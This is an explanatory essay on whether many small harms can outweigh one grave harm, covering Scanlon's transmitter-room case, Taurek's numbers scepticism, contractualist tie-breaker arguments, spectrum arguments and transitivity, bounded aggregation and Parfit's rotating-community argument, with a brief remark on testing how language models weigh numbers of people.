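# Aggregating small harms against one grave harm in moral theory and in machine moral judgment

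## Can many small harms outweigh one grave harm?

Aggregation means adding up harms or benefits to different people in order to decide what someone ought to do. Health services do this whenever they set a budget, since money that treats minor ailments in many patients could instead have extended a few lives. Philosophers dispute how far the adding can go. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, asks whether we should let one person suffer a grave harm to spare enough other people a minor one. The argument has run since the 1970s, and Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, judges that it has reached a "curious stalemate".

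### Three cases

The best-known case in the debate comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm and mashed his hand, and it is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match to many viewers, and the match will not end for another hour. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Should they free him now or when the match is over?

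Waiting would leave Jones in severe pain for an hour but would not worsen his injury, while freeing him immediately would make each viewer miss fifteen minutes of football. Scanlon does not say how many people are watching, and a reader who would free Jones at once is unlikely to ask. Retellings often change the stakes. *How to Count Sore Throats*, by Bourguignon and Mossé, makes the match the World Cup final, and in some popular versions Jones dies.

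Some commenters on Bertram's post tried to avoid the choice. One objected that nobody could be sure Jones would get no worse, since the shocks might set off a heart condition. That would be a good reason to act quickly in a real emergency, but it adds a risk of death to Jones's side, where Scanlon's case has only pain. Another pointed out that half-time lasts about fifteen minutes, so with an hour of the match left, the rescuers might be able to free Jones during the break without anyone missing any play. The case works as a test only if the viewers would miss some of the match and Jones would suffer nothing beyond the hour of pain.

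Most philosophers who discuss the case would free him at once, however many people are watching. But Bourguignon and Mossé describe a choice between rescuing one person from death and rescuing 1,000 others from full-body paralysis, and they judge that one should prevent the paralyses. Each of the thousand would lose less than the person who would die, so if they should be rescued first, it must be partly because there are more of them. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, reports that many people hold a similar belief about saving a large number from being permanently bedridden.

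*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) replaces the paralyses with mild headaches. Many people who think the thousand paralyses outweigh the death deny that any number of headaches would. They add up harms to different people in one case but not in the other, and they need to explain why.

### Claims, and three ways of weighing them

In this debate, a claim is a person's moral call on an agent to spare them a harm or give them a benefit. It need not be a right. For Bourguignon and Mossé, anyone who has an interest in not bearing a burden has a claim against it. Tomlin uses a measure of strength taken from Voorhoeve, on which a person's claim is stronger the more help would raise their well-being and the worse off they would be without it. Suppose two patients have the same migraine, and one is also badly ill with something else. A pill would do each of them the same good, but the one who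 is worse off has the stronger claim to it.

The outweighing number for a small harm and a grave harm is the smallest number of people whose small harms together outweigh one person's grave harm. Such a number may not exist, and three positions differ on when it does.

Under full aggregation, claims of any size add up, so enough small ones always outweigh a large one. Under non-aggregation, the claims of different people never add up, so the strongest single claim takes priority. Under limited aggregation, weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if each is close enough to it in strength.

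| | Jones's hour of shocks against any number of viewers | One death against 1,000 paralyses | One death against any number of mild headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Wait, if enough people are watching | Prevent the paralyses | Prevent the headaches, if there are enough of them |
| Non-aggregation | Free Jones now | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |
| Limited aggregation | Free Jones now | Prevent the paralyses | Prevent the death |

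Tomlin calls full aggregation Pure Aggregation and non-aggregation Anti-Aggregation, and Brown calls limited aggregation the Close Enough View. In the table, all three positions concern whom an agent ought to help. The philosopher Larry Temkin defends a version of limited aggregation that instead concerns which outcomes are better or worse. As Tomlin points out, a person could accept Temkin's view and still be a consequentialist, someone who thinks we are always required to bring about the best outcome.

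The bottom row matches what many people say about the two cases involving death. Tomlin considers this the main attraction of limited aggregation, though he argues against the usual form of it. People who prefer one of the other rows think some of those reactions are wrong. Full aggregationists doubt, among other things, that anyone can explain why we should stop adding up harms at the point where limited aggregation does. Non-aggregationists argue that no one person suffers the total harm.

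Scanlon has changed his position on aggregation. Contractualism, the theory in his 1998 book, makes an act wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so lesser complaints cannot combine to outweigh one person's weightier complaint. That puts the theory in the middle row, although one passage in the book favours counting harms that are serious enough to be "relevant" to a graver one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's 2002 remark that he had been under no illusion that he had solved the problem. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls it a mistake to have barred aggregation altogether, though he would still free Jones at once. His present view is close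 to the bottom row, except that he thinks whether a harm counts depends on more than its size.

### Putting numbers on the cases

To make the differences exact, suppose that a claim to escape death has a strength of 1,000, a claim to escape full-body paralysis 600, Jones's claim to escape his shocks 200, a claim to escape a mild headache 1, and a viewer's claim to fifteen minutes of football 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the strengths of such claims, and the value for football could be smaller.

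Full aggregation favours the many when n, the number of people with the small claim, is greater than S ÷ s, where S is the strength of the one grave claim and s is the strength of each small claim. For Jones and the viewers, 200 ÷ 0.1 is 2,000, so 2,001 viewers are enough to outweigh him. An audience of a million has claims that total 100,000, five hundred times the strength of his. For death and headaches, 1,000 ÷ 1 is 1,000, so more than 1,000 headaches outweigh a death. For death and paralysis, 1,000 ÷ 600 is about 1.7, so two paralyses outweigh a death. The thousand paralyses in the original case total 600,000.

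Different strengths would change these outweighing numbers but not eliminate them. If Jones's shocks were twice as bad, at 400, it would take 4,001 viewers to outweigh his claim. In the popular version where he dies, it would take 10,001. As long as the grave claim has finite strength and the small claim has any strength at all, S ÷ s is finite, and one can always imagine a larger crowd. The full aggregationist's verdict on the headaches therefore follows from adding the claims, not from the particular figures chosen.

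A non-aggregationist needs only the order of the claims' strengths, with death above paralysis and Jones's shocks above missed football. A limited aggregationist also needs their sizes, first to check which claims are close enough in strength to count and then to add up those that are. On the stipulated figures, a paralysis claim is 60 per cent as strong as a death claim, a headache claim is a thousandth as strong as a death claim, and a viewer's claim is one two-thousandth as strong as Jones's. A limited aggregationist can therefore reach the verdicts in the bottom row for all three cases with a cut-off anywhere between a thousandth and 60 per cent.

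One can also doubt that claims have strengths of this kind. Scanlon thinks we have no clear idea of how strong a reason is apart from judgements about whether it would be sufficient in a given choice. He says that extending his argument to deaths and paraplegia would require specifying how many cases of paraplegia balance one death, and that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh fewer greater ones. The stipulated strengths can show how each position works, but they are not evidence for any position.

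The same arithmetic applies to software that reaches a moral verdict by scoring each consideration, or each person an act affects, and adding the scores. If every additional person adds to the total, the program will favour a large enough crowd over Jones, whether or not its designer considered aggregation. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, do not program in a formula for weighing numbers of people, so it takes testing to find out whether the models' moral verdicts follow a sum.

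### Doing harm, and benefits that may not count

Some of the force of these cases comes from factors other than aggregation, such as the difference between doing harm and failing to help. In the two cases about death, the agent only chooses whom to save, and the person who loses out dies of something the agent did not cause. As Tomlin notes, a person could agree that preventing enough headaches takes priority over saving a life and still deny that anyone may kill to prevent them. Nor would it follow that the one person must give up her own life for the headache sufferers. Full aggregation about whom to save is compatible with strict limits on what people may do to one another, so accepting it does not commit anyone to permitting killing.

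The transmitter room case is less well controlled in this respect. Scanlon calls Jones a technician, which suggests that he works for the station, and the station presumably owns the equipment shocking him. The urge to free him at once may come partly from what an employer owes its staff, in which case it would be weaker if passers-by had to choose between helping Jones and a crowd of strangers.

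A commenter on Bertram's post, signed Ben, raised the related difficulty that freeing Jones rescues him from a harm, while the viewers would only go without a benefit. Someone who thinks preventing harms matters more than granting benefits therefore has a reason to favour Jones that does not depend on any view about aggregation. On the stipulated strengths, if a benefit counts for only a tenth as much as a harm of the same size, a viewer's claim falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the outweighing number rises from 2,001 to 20,001. A World Cup match has far more viewers than that, so a discount of this size does not change the full aggregationist's verdict. The headache case avoids the difficulty because everyone in it stands to suffer a harm.

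Other readers doubt that the viewers' pleasure counts at all against a man's agony. If each viewer's claim has zero strength, the case no longer distinguishes aggregationists from their opponents, because the claims add up to zero and even a full aggregationist would free Jones. But it is hard to believe that the viewers' interest in the match is worth nothing. Scanlon thinks that the number of people watching does bear on when a station should shut down its transmitter for routine maintenance, and that it ought to choose a time that interrupts as few of them as possible.

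Missing the football matters when the alternative is to do the maintenance on another day, but Scanlon suggests that it may have no bearing on the choice when the alternative is to leave Jones in pain. He suggests that whether it does depends on the decision, the relationships between the people involved, and how much each would lose. A full aggregationist has to reject this, because on her view each viewer's loss of 0.1 is added to the total in both decisions. If 2,001 people are watching, Jones has to wait.

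## Why deny that small harms to different people add up?

The verdict that Jones has to wait comes from adding up 2,001 losses that fall on 2,001 different people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued against such sums because no one suffers the total loss. He concluded that the numbers should not count even in a choice between one death and fifty, which is further than most opponents of aggregation want to go. Much of the later work on his side tries to keep his objection to adding up losses without accepting that conclusion.

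### Nobody suffers the total

Taurek takes his main case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In it, he has a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, he ought to save the five, because five deaths are worse than one and he should prevent the worse outcome.

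Taurek understands the claim that an outcome is worse for a particular person, or relative to some purpose, but he has no satisfactory account of what it would be for an outcome to be simply worse. He imagines that the drug belongs to the one person, David, and that someone urges David to give it up because five deaths would be far worse than his own. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and each of the five could say the same about theirs. Taurek does not think David morally deficient for preferring to live.

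Taurek makes the same argument about pain. Suppose a woman could spare a stranger a lesser pain by submitting to a considerable one. Taurek sees no reason why she should. Now suppose her sacrifice would also spare any number of other strangers a lesser pain each. Each stranger can offer her only his own pain as a reason. Since none of those reasons is good enough, Taurek concludes that she has no good reason to suffer for the group either. He says that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine.

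He argues that a harm matters because of what it means to the person who suffers it. Each person suffers only their own harm, however many others are suffering too, so the total of several people's harms is not a harm to anyone. He concludes that an agent deciding whom to help should compare what one person stands to lose with what any other single person stands to lose, and ignore the total.

Taurek would treat objects differently from people. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they would be worth five times as much to him. But he cares about the loss of a person's arm only because that person would miss it.

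If John Taurek could save either one person or five others, he would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, because he finds no larger harm on the side of the five. He would do the same with fifty on one side. He does accept that when a volcano erupts on an island, a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to evacuate the crowded end first. The islanders own the ship in common, and if none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, they could all have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the greater number, since it would give each of them the best chance of rescue. If most of them were known to live in the north, the southerners would have no such reason to agree.

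Taurek's position differs from non-aggregation as defined above, because he does not think the strongest claim must win. He would permit someone to save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit sets out the argument for this as two premises. The man whose arm is at stake would be permitted to save it himself, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do. Parfit asks whether anything about the man's situation could make his duties differ from ours. The obvious candidate is that he would lose his arm by saving the other person, while we would lose nothing. Taurek replies that a third party may take as much interest in the man's welfare as the man himself does. That reply is weak when the third party has no tie to him, since most people think a person's permission to favour himself does not extend to every bystander.

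*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) criticizes the main argument differently. It grants that no one's loss gets bigger because others suffer the same loss, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, also agrees with Taurek that losses to different people do not sum, but argues that the numbers are always relevant and may sometimes decide the matter. He imagines a choice between saving a planet with ten billion inhabitants and saving a space capsule with one, which Taurek's view would settle by a coin toss.

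These critics accept Taurek's first three steps and reject the fourth. Nobody suffers the total, but it does not follow that an agent has no more reason to help five people than to help one. A full aggregationist who gives a million football viewers a combined claim of 100,000 only has to believe that each viewer adds a little to the case for waiting, not that there is a pain of that size. Taurek also denies that each viewer adds to the case, but his denial does not follow from the fact that no one feels the sum.

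Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, finds it "radically baffling" that Taurek grants that more is better for trinkets and for one person's pleasures but denies that two happy lives are better than one. Suppose a rescuer can save A, or B, or B and C together. Saving B and C is better than saving B alone, since C gains and nobody loses. Yet Taurek would toss a coin between A and B, and also between A and the pair. If a coin toss meant that the two options were equally good, saving B alone would be as good as saving B and C. To avoid that result, he has to deny that we can compare the value of saving different people in this way.

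### Trading within one life and between lives

People often accept a small harm to avoid a larger one later, such as an unpleasant hour at the dentist to prevent months of toothache. This is reasonable because the person who has the bad hour also gets the relief. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society as though it were one person making such a trade. As Scanlon summarises it, utilitarians replace impartial concern for different individuals with the general happiness, which they judge as a spectator would if he felt everyone's pleasures and pains as his own.

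Such a spectator might sensibly let the match go on, because he would feel a million small disappointments and one man's shocks, and he could prefer the shocks. But no such spectator exists, and Jones gets nothing in return for his hour of pain. Suikkanen makes the same objection in *What We Owe to Many* (2004) by asking who could justify the pain to Jones. No one has the viewers' combined enjoyment, so no one can tell him how bad it would be to lose it.

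Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. Thomas Nagel drew a different picture of impartiality from it, which Steuwer (2020) adopts in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*. An impartial agent imagines being each affected person in turn and takes on each person's concerns, but does not merge them into one point of view. The agent then looks for principles that everyone could accept from their own point of view.

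Someone who denies that small harms to different people add up can still add up harms to the same person. Scanlon borrows Parfit's example of pollution that shortens other people's lives by less than a minute each time. If a million people each shortened one woman's life by half a minute, she would lose 500,000 minutes, or nearly a year, and would have a serious complaint. If one act shortened a million people's lives by half a minute each, the total would be the same, but no one would lose more than half a minute. Someone who counts only total minutes has to treat the two cases alike, while an opponent of aggregation can object to the first without objecting to the second.

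The separateness of persons is a good reply to anyone who defends adding up harms by comparing society to a prudent individual, but it is less effective against an aggregationist who doesn't rely on that comparison. She can agree that the viewers are separate people and say that this is why each of them should count. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* compares Taurek's insensitivity to the additional victims with an insensitivity in classical utilitarianism.

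### How Scanlon gets Jones out

Scanlon's contractualism gives a reason for leaving totals out, which Taurek's argument does not. Scanlon wants moral principles that we can justify to each person they affect. If someone complains about how a principle treats her, we should be able to tell her that we took her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. So people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and only for personal reasons, which come from how living under it would affect their lives. Parfit called this rule the individualist restriction. No one person suffers the combined harm, so no one has a personal reason to object to the total.

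Suikkanen shows how the rule leads to Jones's rescue. The argument below uses Scanlon's own version of the case and the illustrative strengths given above.

1. Consider a principle that permits the rescuers to wait until the match is over. Jones has a personal reason to reject it, the hour of shocks, with a strength of 200.
2. Consider a principle that requires them to turn off the transmitter now. Each viewer has a personal reason to reject it, the loss of fifteen minutes of football, with a strength of 0.1.
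3. The viewers cannot pool their reasons. No viewer loses more because others are watching, and the audience as a whole is not someone who could object.
4. The strongest objection to waiting is therefore 200, and the strongest objection to rescue is 0.1.
5. Jones can reasonably reject the principle that permits waiting, and no viewer can reasonably reject the one that requires rescue. It would be wrong to wait.

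The size of the audience does not appear in any of these steps, so a billion viewers would make no difference.

Scanlon also insists that people may object to the general effects of living under a principle, not only to its effects on one occasion. A viewer could therefore complain that a rule of immediate rescue would interrupt many matches over the years, and she could legitimately add up the interruptions because they would all fall on her. But if each harms her by 0.1, it would take 2,000 of them, or 500 hours of lost football, to match what Jones suffers in an hour, so few viewers would ever have a complaint as strong as Jones's.

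The argument uses pairwise comparison, in which the agent compares each person's claim with the claims on the other side one at a time, never with several at once. Jones's claim is stronger than each viewer's, so he has priority. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines different conceptions of this method and what it means for claims to balance each other or break a tie. Balancing and tie-breaking become important when people on both sides stand to lose the same thing.

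### One against two

Suikkanen describes two sinking boats, with A in one and B and C in the other. A rescuer can reach only one boat in time. Pairwise comparison weighs A's claim against B's and then against C's, and each claim has a strength of 1,000. Since no one's claim is stronger than anyone else's, it seems that the rescuer may save A and let B and C drown. Scanlon thought this clearly wrong when he wrote his 1998 book, as nearly everyone does.

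Contractualism may even require Taurek's coin toss. If the rescuer saves B and C without a toss, A can complain of certain death, whereas a toss gives all three an even chance, so no one's complaint seems as strong. This argument depends on judging the toss by people's chances beforehand, not by who ends up drowning. Suikkanen thinks tossing a coin here is so obviously wrong that, if contractualism required it, that would count heavily against the theory.

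Kamm devised the tie-breaker argument, and Scanlon took it up. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or B, but not both. Their claims are equal, so the rescuer may save either. Now suppose C is in the boat with B. If a principle still permits saving A, C's presence makes no difference to what the rescuer may do, and C can complain that the principle gives no weight to her life. The rescuer can meet her complaint by treating her claim as breaking the tie between A and B. C could therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits saving A alone.

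Otsuka, who calls views like Taurek's "numbers skepticism", objected that this argument still relies on adding claims together. C's claim alone only equals A's. It can break a tie only because B's claim already matches A's, so A loses to B's and C's claims combined. Suikkanen replies that A's and B's claims neutralise each other, leaving only C's, and that B survives because she is lucky enough to be in the same boat as C. But the rescuer could equally well have matched A's claim with C's and called C the lucky one, and neither B's claim nor C's would be enough without the other.

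The argument has another gap, since a rescuer can give C weight without being required to save the larger group. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposes spinning a wheel with a slot for each person and saving everyone in the winner's boat. A would have a one-in-three chance of rescue, and B and C would each have a two-in-three chance. C's presence improves B's odds, so C cannot say that being there made no difference. Steuwer accepts that the tie-breaker argument fails for this reason but rejects the lottery, objecting that it gives people with equal claims unequal chances.

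Zhang thinks Scanlon's solution fails and offers his own individualist justification for aggregation. Scanlon now concedes that Otsuka was right. C's complaint about being ignored does not give her a further personal reason to reject the principle, and her reason to go on living is no stronger than A's.

In his new argument, A has to decide whether she can reasonably reject a principle that lets the rescuer save B and C, and she must consider both B's reason to live and C's. Scanlon points out that reasons bearing on one person's decision add up all the time. A father who would like to stay at work writing a paper has more reason to go home if his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice than if only one of them wants him there. In the same way, B's reason and C's both bear on A's decision. B's reason counterbalances A's own, and nothing counterbalances C's, so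 it is unreasonable for A to reject the principle.

This shows why saving two is permissible. To show that it is required, Scanlon has to explain how someone in a larger group can object to being left behind, even though her companions' reasons are not hers. If a rescuer can save either W, X, Y and Z or A, B and C, W might object to a principle that permits saving the three. She cannot add the other three lives in her group to her own reason for objecting. But if her objection succeeds, X, Y and Z also live, and their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C. W's own reason is then unopposed, which is enough to justify her objection. So on Scanlon's account, the reasons against rejecting a principle can add up, but a reason for rejecting it must belong to one person.

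Steuwer says this still avoids sums, and draws an analogy with finding out which of two sets is larger. One can count the members of each set and compare the totals, or pair the members off and see which set has some left over. Someone who could not count could still pair them off. Steuwer calls pairing off claims in this way "balancing". A's claim is paired with B's and C's is left over, without anyone working out a total.

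Pairing off claims is different from adding them up, but when all claims are equally strong, both methods favor the larger of two finite groups, since it has members left over after pairing. When claims are unequal, pairing needs a rate of exchange between harms, and Scanlon admits he has no general account of one. If every pair of harms had such a rate, a thousand headaches might balance a death, and one more headache would decide the case in favor of preventing the headaches. To avoid this result, someone who balances claims must deny that every pair of harms has a rate, and so needs a further reason for not counting headaches against a death.

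### Respect, and the price of refusing every sum

Steuwer rejects adding up small harms to different people because he thinks it disrespects those whom an agent fails to save. Each of them, he argues, is entitled to a justification that does not trivialise what they stand to lose. It would be disrespectful to tell a dying woman that no one can save her because the doctors are busy preventing headaches, however many headaches there were. The headache sufferers have no comparable complaint if a stranger saves her instead, because none of them would have been entitled to spare themselves a headache rather than save her life.

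A full aggregationist can question both parts of this argument. She gives the dying woman's claim a thousand times the weight of a headache, and the explanation sounds insulting mainly to someone who already thinks that headaches should not be weighed against a life. The second part concerns what each sufferer could demand alone. Taurek inferred that a group has no case if none of its members has one, and the aggregationist rejects that inference here too.

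Steuwer's view differs from strict non-aggregation in what it allows for harms closer in size to death. A strict non-aggregationist must save the one life whether a thousand people or a million would otherwise become paralysed. The tie-breaker never applies, because each of their claims is weaker than the single person's. The same would hold if each of the million had a claim of 999, since any difference in strength gives the single person priority.

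Few opponents of full aggregation will accept that, and Steuwer reports that most of them want the numbers to count when the harms are equal or similar. He does not think that respect for the dying person rules this out. Her claim may compete with the weaker claims of many people who would be entitled to protect themselves from paralysis instead of saving her. She can insist that the agent weigh her claim against theirs, but not that it take priority over any number of them. Steuwer thinks a claim keeps some force even when another balances it, which is why a rescuer facing one person in each boat still has to save somebody.

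Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, proposes that contractualists who want to allow aggregation either limit it directly, by matching claims in sequence, or adopt a "mixed solution" that does not limit it. Scanlon's 1998 remark about "relevant" harms points towards the first option. Contractualists who take it can justify saving a thousand people from paralysis over one from death, but they must then explain why a thousand headaches, or a billion, may not be matched against a death in the same way.

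## Why think that enough small harms must outweigh a grave one?

Anyone who accepts that a thousand paralyses outweigh a death has to say which harms, if any, are too small to outweigh a death in any number. Full aggregationists argue that there is no good place to draw that line, and they start from comparisons that most of their opponents accept.

### From one death to a quadrillion headaches

A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone thinks one person's sprained ankle is worse than mild headaches for billions of people. Enough sprained ankles also seem worse than one broken ankle. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that we can repeat this step with worse and worse harms, up to death.

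Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Each harm in the chain below is milder than the one above it, and a thousand times as many people suffer it. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Harm to each person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A | Death | 1 |
| B | Full-body paralysis | 1,000 |
| C | Loss of an arm | 1 million |
| D | Broken leg | 1 billion |
| E | Sprained ankle | 1 trillion |
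| F | Mild headache | 1 quadrillion |

Many people already accept that B is worse than A. If C is worse than B, and so on down the table, then F is worse than A. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) calls the argument's two premises replacement and transitivity. Replacement is the claim that things get worse if a harm becomes slightly milder but vastly more people suffer it. Transitivity is the claim that if C is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A.

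If someone doubts one of the drops in the table, perhaps the one from a lost arm to a broken leg, the argument can use smaller drops. Bentham's Bulldog starts with one person in scalding water at 200 degrees, then compares 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees, then 10,000 people at 199.98. If the chain ended at 110 degrees, it would have 9,000 steps, and the last would involve 100^9,000 people, a number with 18,001 digits. There will never be that many people, but the argument only concerns which outcome would be worse.

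The steps must reach the mildest harm. If the water cooled by ten degrees, then five, then two and a half, halving each time, it would never cool by more than twenty, however many steps there were. Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that some spectrum arguments are invalid, but the table does reach headaches, in five steps, so it avoids this particular problem.

If both premises are true, some number of headaches is worse than a death, and on the figures in the table a quadrillion is enough. It does not follow that we should multiply the badness of one headache by the number of headaches. On the strengths stipulated earlier, simple addition needs only 1,001 headaches to outweigh a death. If the badness of headaches grew with the square root of their number, it would take 1,000,001, and every step in the table could still hold. Norcross addresses consequentialists,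 but the conclusion is about which outcome is worse, so non-consequentialists can accept it and still save the one person.

### Can "worse than" go round in a circle?

Temkin accepts the steps but rejects the conclusion. In the version Norcross examines, which Temkin adapted from Stuart Rachels, one person with an extraordinarily long life suffers all the pain. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture, life B four years of slightly less intense torture, and life C eight years of something slightly milder. By life Y, the person has a hangnail for more than 33 million years. Temkin thinks that each life is worse than the one before it, but that Y is better than A. He concludes that "better than" is not transitive.

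In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) distinguishes two views of the goodness of outcomes. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains. Each outcome then has its own degree of goodness, much as each person has a height, so rankings cannot be circular. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter can depend on which outcomes are being compared. When two tortures are almost equally intense, how long they last may matter most. When the choice is between torture and a hangnail, someone may think that no matter how much longer the hangnail lasts, this cannot make up for the difference in intensity.

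Giving up transitivity faces several objections. Norcross imagines the driver of a runaway trolley who can direct it towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever he chooses, another option was better, so if he must never choose an option when a better one is available, he has no permissible choice. Bentham's Bulldog adds that someone with circular preferences would pay a penny for each swap and end up with what she started with, three cents poorer. He grants that some decision theories avoid this, but he finds them implausible because they make a trade's merits depend on past or future trades. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) argues that, in versions of Temkin's argument that mix good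 and bad experiences, an opponent of transitivity has to rank something good below something that is not good.

Giving up transitivity does not remove the sudden break either. Suppose we compare each link in the chain directly with the single torture at the top, without relying on transitivity. Enough people suffering slightly less than torture would be worse than one torture, but on Temkin's view no number of hangnails would be. So there must be two neighbouring intensities where enough victims at the higher one would outweigh the torture but no number at the lower one would. Theron Pummer calls this hypersensitivity. In *Spectrum Arguments and Hypersensitivity* (2018), he argues that there is strong independent reason to reject the combination of claims that conflicts with transitivity, so the conflict is not a strong reason to abandon transitivity.

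Temkin's version has less bearing than Norcross's on cases where the harms fall on different people. A non-aggregationist can accept that 33 million years with a hangnail would be worse for one person than two years of torture, and still reject the table because its harms fall on different people.

### Looking for the link that breaks

Someone who accepts transitivity but thinks one death is worse than any number of headaches has to reject Replacement at some point. Norcross considers the idea that death is a "super misfortune", worse than any number of lesser harms. This would make one person's death worse than every sentient being in the universe suffering severe mutilation. He finds it even less plausible that Replacement fails between lesser harms, such as a lost arm and a broken leg.

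He also considers whether a death and a vast number of headaches might be incomparable, so that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. This would block the conclusion, but people who resist it usually think that letting people have headaches is right and killing someone to prevent them is wrong. Incomparability would not distinguish between the two options in this way.

Dale Dorsey has defended some kind of threshold, which Julius Schönherr criticises in a reply to Dorsey and Voorhoeve. Schönherr thinks that if the best arguments against letting headaches outweigh a life fail, their failure is some evidence that headaches do outweigh it. In March 2026, readers of Bentham's Bulldog suggested other places for a break. One proposed the point at which pain becomes unbearable. Another argued that a speck of dust and an act of torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits,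 so suffering comes in distinct states rather than on one scale. A third compared pain to water in a thimble, which will eventually all evaporate if someone warms it slightly and adds more water at every step.

In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that small changes can have large effects in nature, but does not think that a tiny difference in how bad a pain is can make an unlimited moral difference. Whether someone can bear a pain might depend on the colour of the light in the room. If unbearable pains outweighed any number of bearable ones, changing the light could be worse than inflicting torture on vastly more people.

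The commenters can reply that the step is not tiny if the quality of the experience changes abruptly, whatever its cause. Bentham's Bulldog offers another way past this gap, which uses duration. The chain starts with an unbearable pain that lasts ten minutes. Each step takes a second off and multiplies the number of victims by 100,000, so after 599 steps a huge number of people have an unbearable pain for one second each. The next step replaces each of those pains with a ten-minute pain that is only just bearable. Anyone who rejects this chain must say either that taking off a second made things better at some point, even though 100,000 times as many people suffered, or that one second of unbearable pain outweighs any number of ten-minute pains that are only just bearable. The distinct-states theory makes the second claim easier to believe, but it is still a strong claim.

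### A ceiling on small harms

The philosophy writer Ibrahim Dagher proposes bounded aggregation, the view that pains add up, but each additional person with a given pain makes things worse by less than the person before, and the total approaches a ceiling. *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion* (Dagher, 2025) addresses the similar puzzle of whether a huge population of barely good lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones.

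Suppose pains come in nine grades. However many people suffer the worst grade, the total badness stays below 1,000. This ceiling falls by 100 with each milder grade, to 200 for the mildest. Within a grade, the first person's pain adds half the ceiling, and each further person's pain adds half as much as the one before. The table follows a spectrum argument through the first four grades. Each row after the first uses the fewest people needed to make the total badness greater than in the row above.

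| Grade of pain | Ceiling | First person's pain | People needed | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 900 | 450 | 2 | 675 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 3 | 700 |
| 4 | 700 | 350 | No number is enough | Always below 700 |

The chain breaks at the fourth grade, where grade 3 pain in three people, but no fewer, is worse than any number of grade 4 pains. A single grade 3 pain counts for 400, which is less than the 525 for two grade 4 pains. Philosophers call this weak inferiority, and it is easier to accept than the claim that one pain outweighs any number of pains that are almost as bad.

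The drawback is that the badness of one person's pain now depends on how many other people have it. On these figures the fourth torture victim adds 62.5, less than the 100 that the first person with the mildest pain adds. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a headache on Earth cannot matter less because strangers in a distant galaxy have headaches too. A slower decline would only delay the point at which another torture adds almost nothing. Putting a ceiling only on minor pains would let every torture count in full, but then enough pains just above the line between minor and more serious pains would be worse than any number just below it.

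A ceiling is the clearest alternative to simple addition for people who want the thousand paralyses, but not the headaches, to count against a death. Nojoumian's *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians* develops a related view for those who give priority to the worse off, with an upper bound on the moral significance of benefits. Dagher gives a probability of roughly 0.4 to the view that harms simply add up. Arguments about risk worry him most.

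### When everyone takes a turn

In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), Parfit argues against Scanlon without relying on a chain. He considers the rule that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. A year has 525,600 minutes. Suppose a community faces this choice once for each member, so that everyone is the favoured person exactly once.

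| Size of community | Extra life for each person if the one always gets the year | Extra life for each person if the others always get the minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,001 | 525,600 minutes | 100,000 minutes |
| 525,601 | 525,600 minutes | 525,600 minutes |
| 1,051,201 | 525,600 minutes | 1,051,200 minutes |

In the largest community, everyone loses a year of life if they all follow the rule. Parfit makes the same argument about a rule of sparing one person a year of pain rather than others a minute of it. We can see that the rule gives the wrong result without adding up benefits to different people, because each person can compare her own total under the rule with her total without it.

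The rule starts to make everyone worse off when there are more than 525,600 other people, and simple addition gives the same outweighing number. If the lesson carries over to a single choice, Parfit has shown something close to linear addition for benefits of this kind. This assumes that minutes of pain add up evenly within a life. A million scattered minutes of pain may be easier to bear than a million continuous ones, in which case the outweighing number would be higher but still finite.

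An opponent of aggregation can reply that everyone who gives up minutes in the series also gets a year, so the trade is not between strangers. In a single choice, one person gains a year and the others get nothing. Scanlon lets people object to the general effects of living under a principle, so a contractualist can reject the rule for this community because each member could complain of losing a year herself. If the choice comes up only once, no one but the favoured person stands to lose more than a minute.

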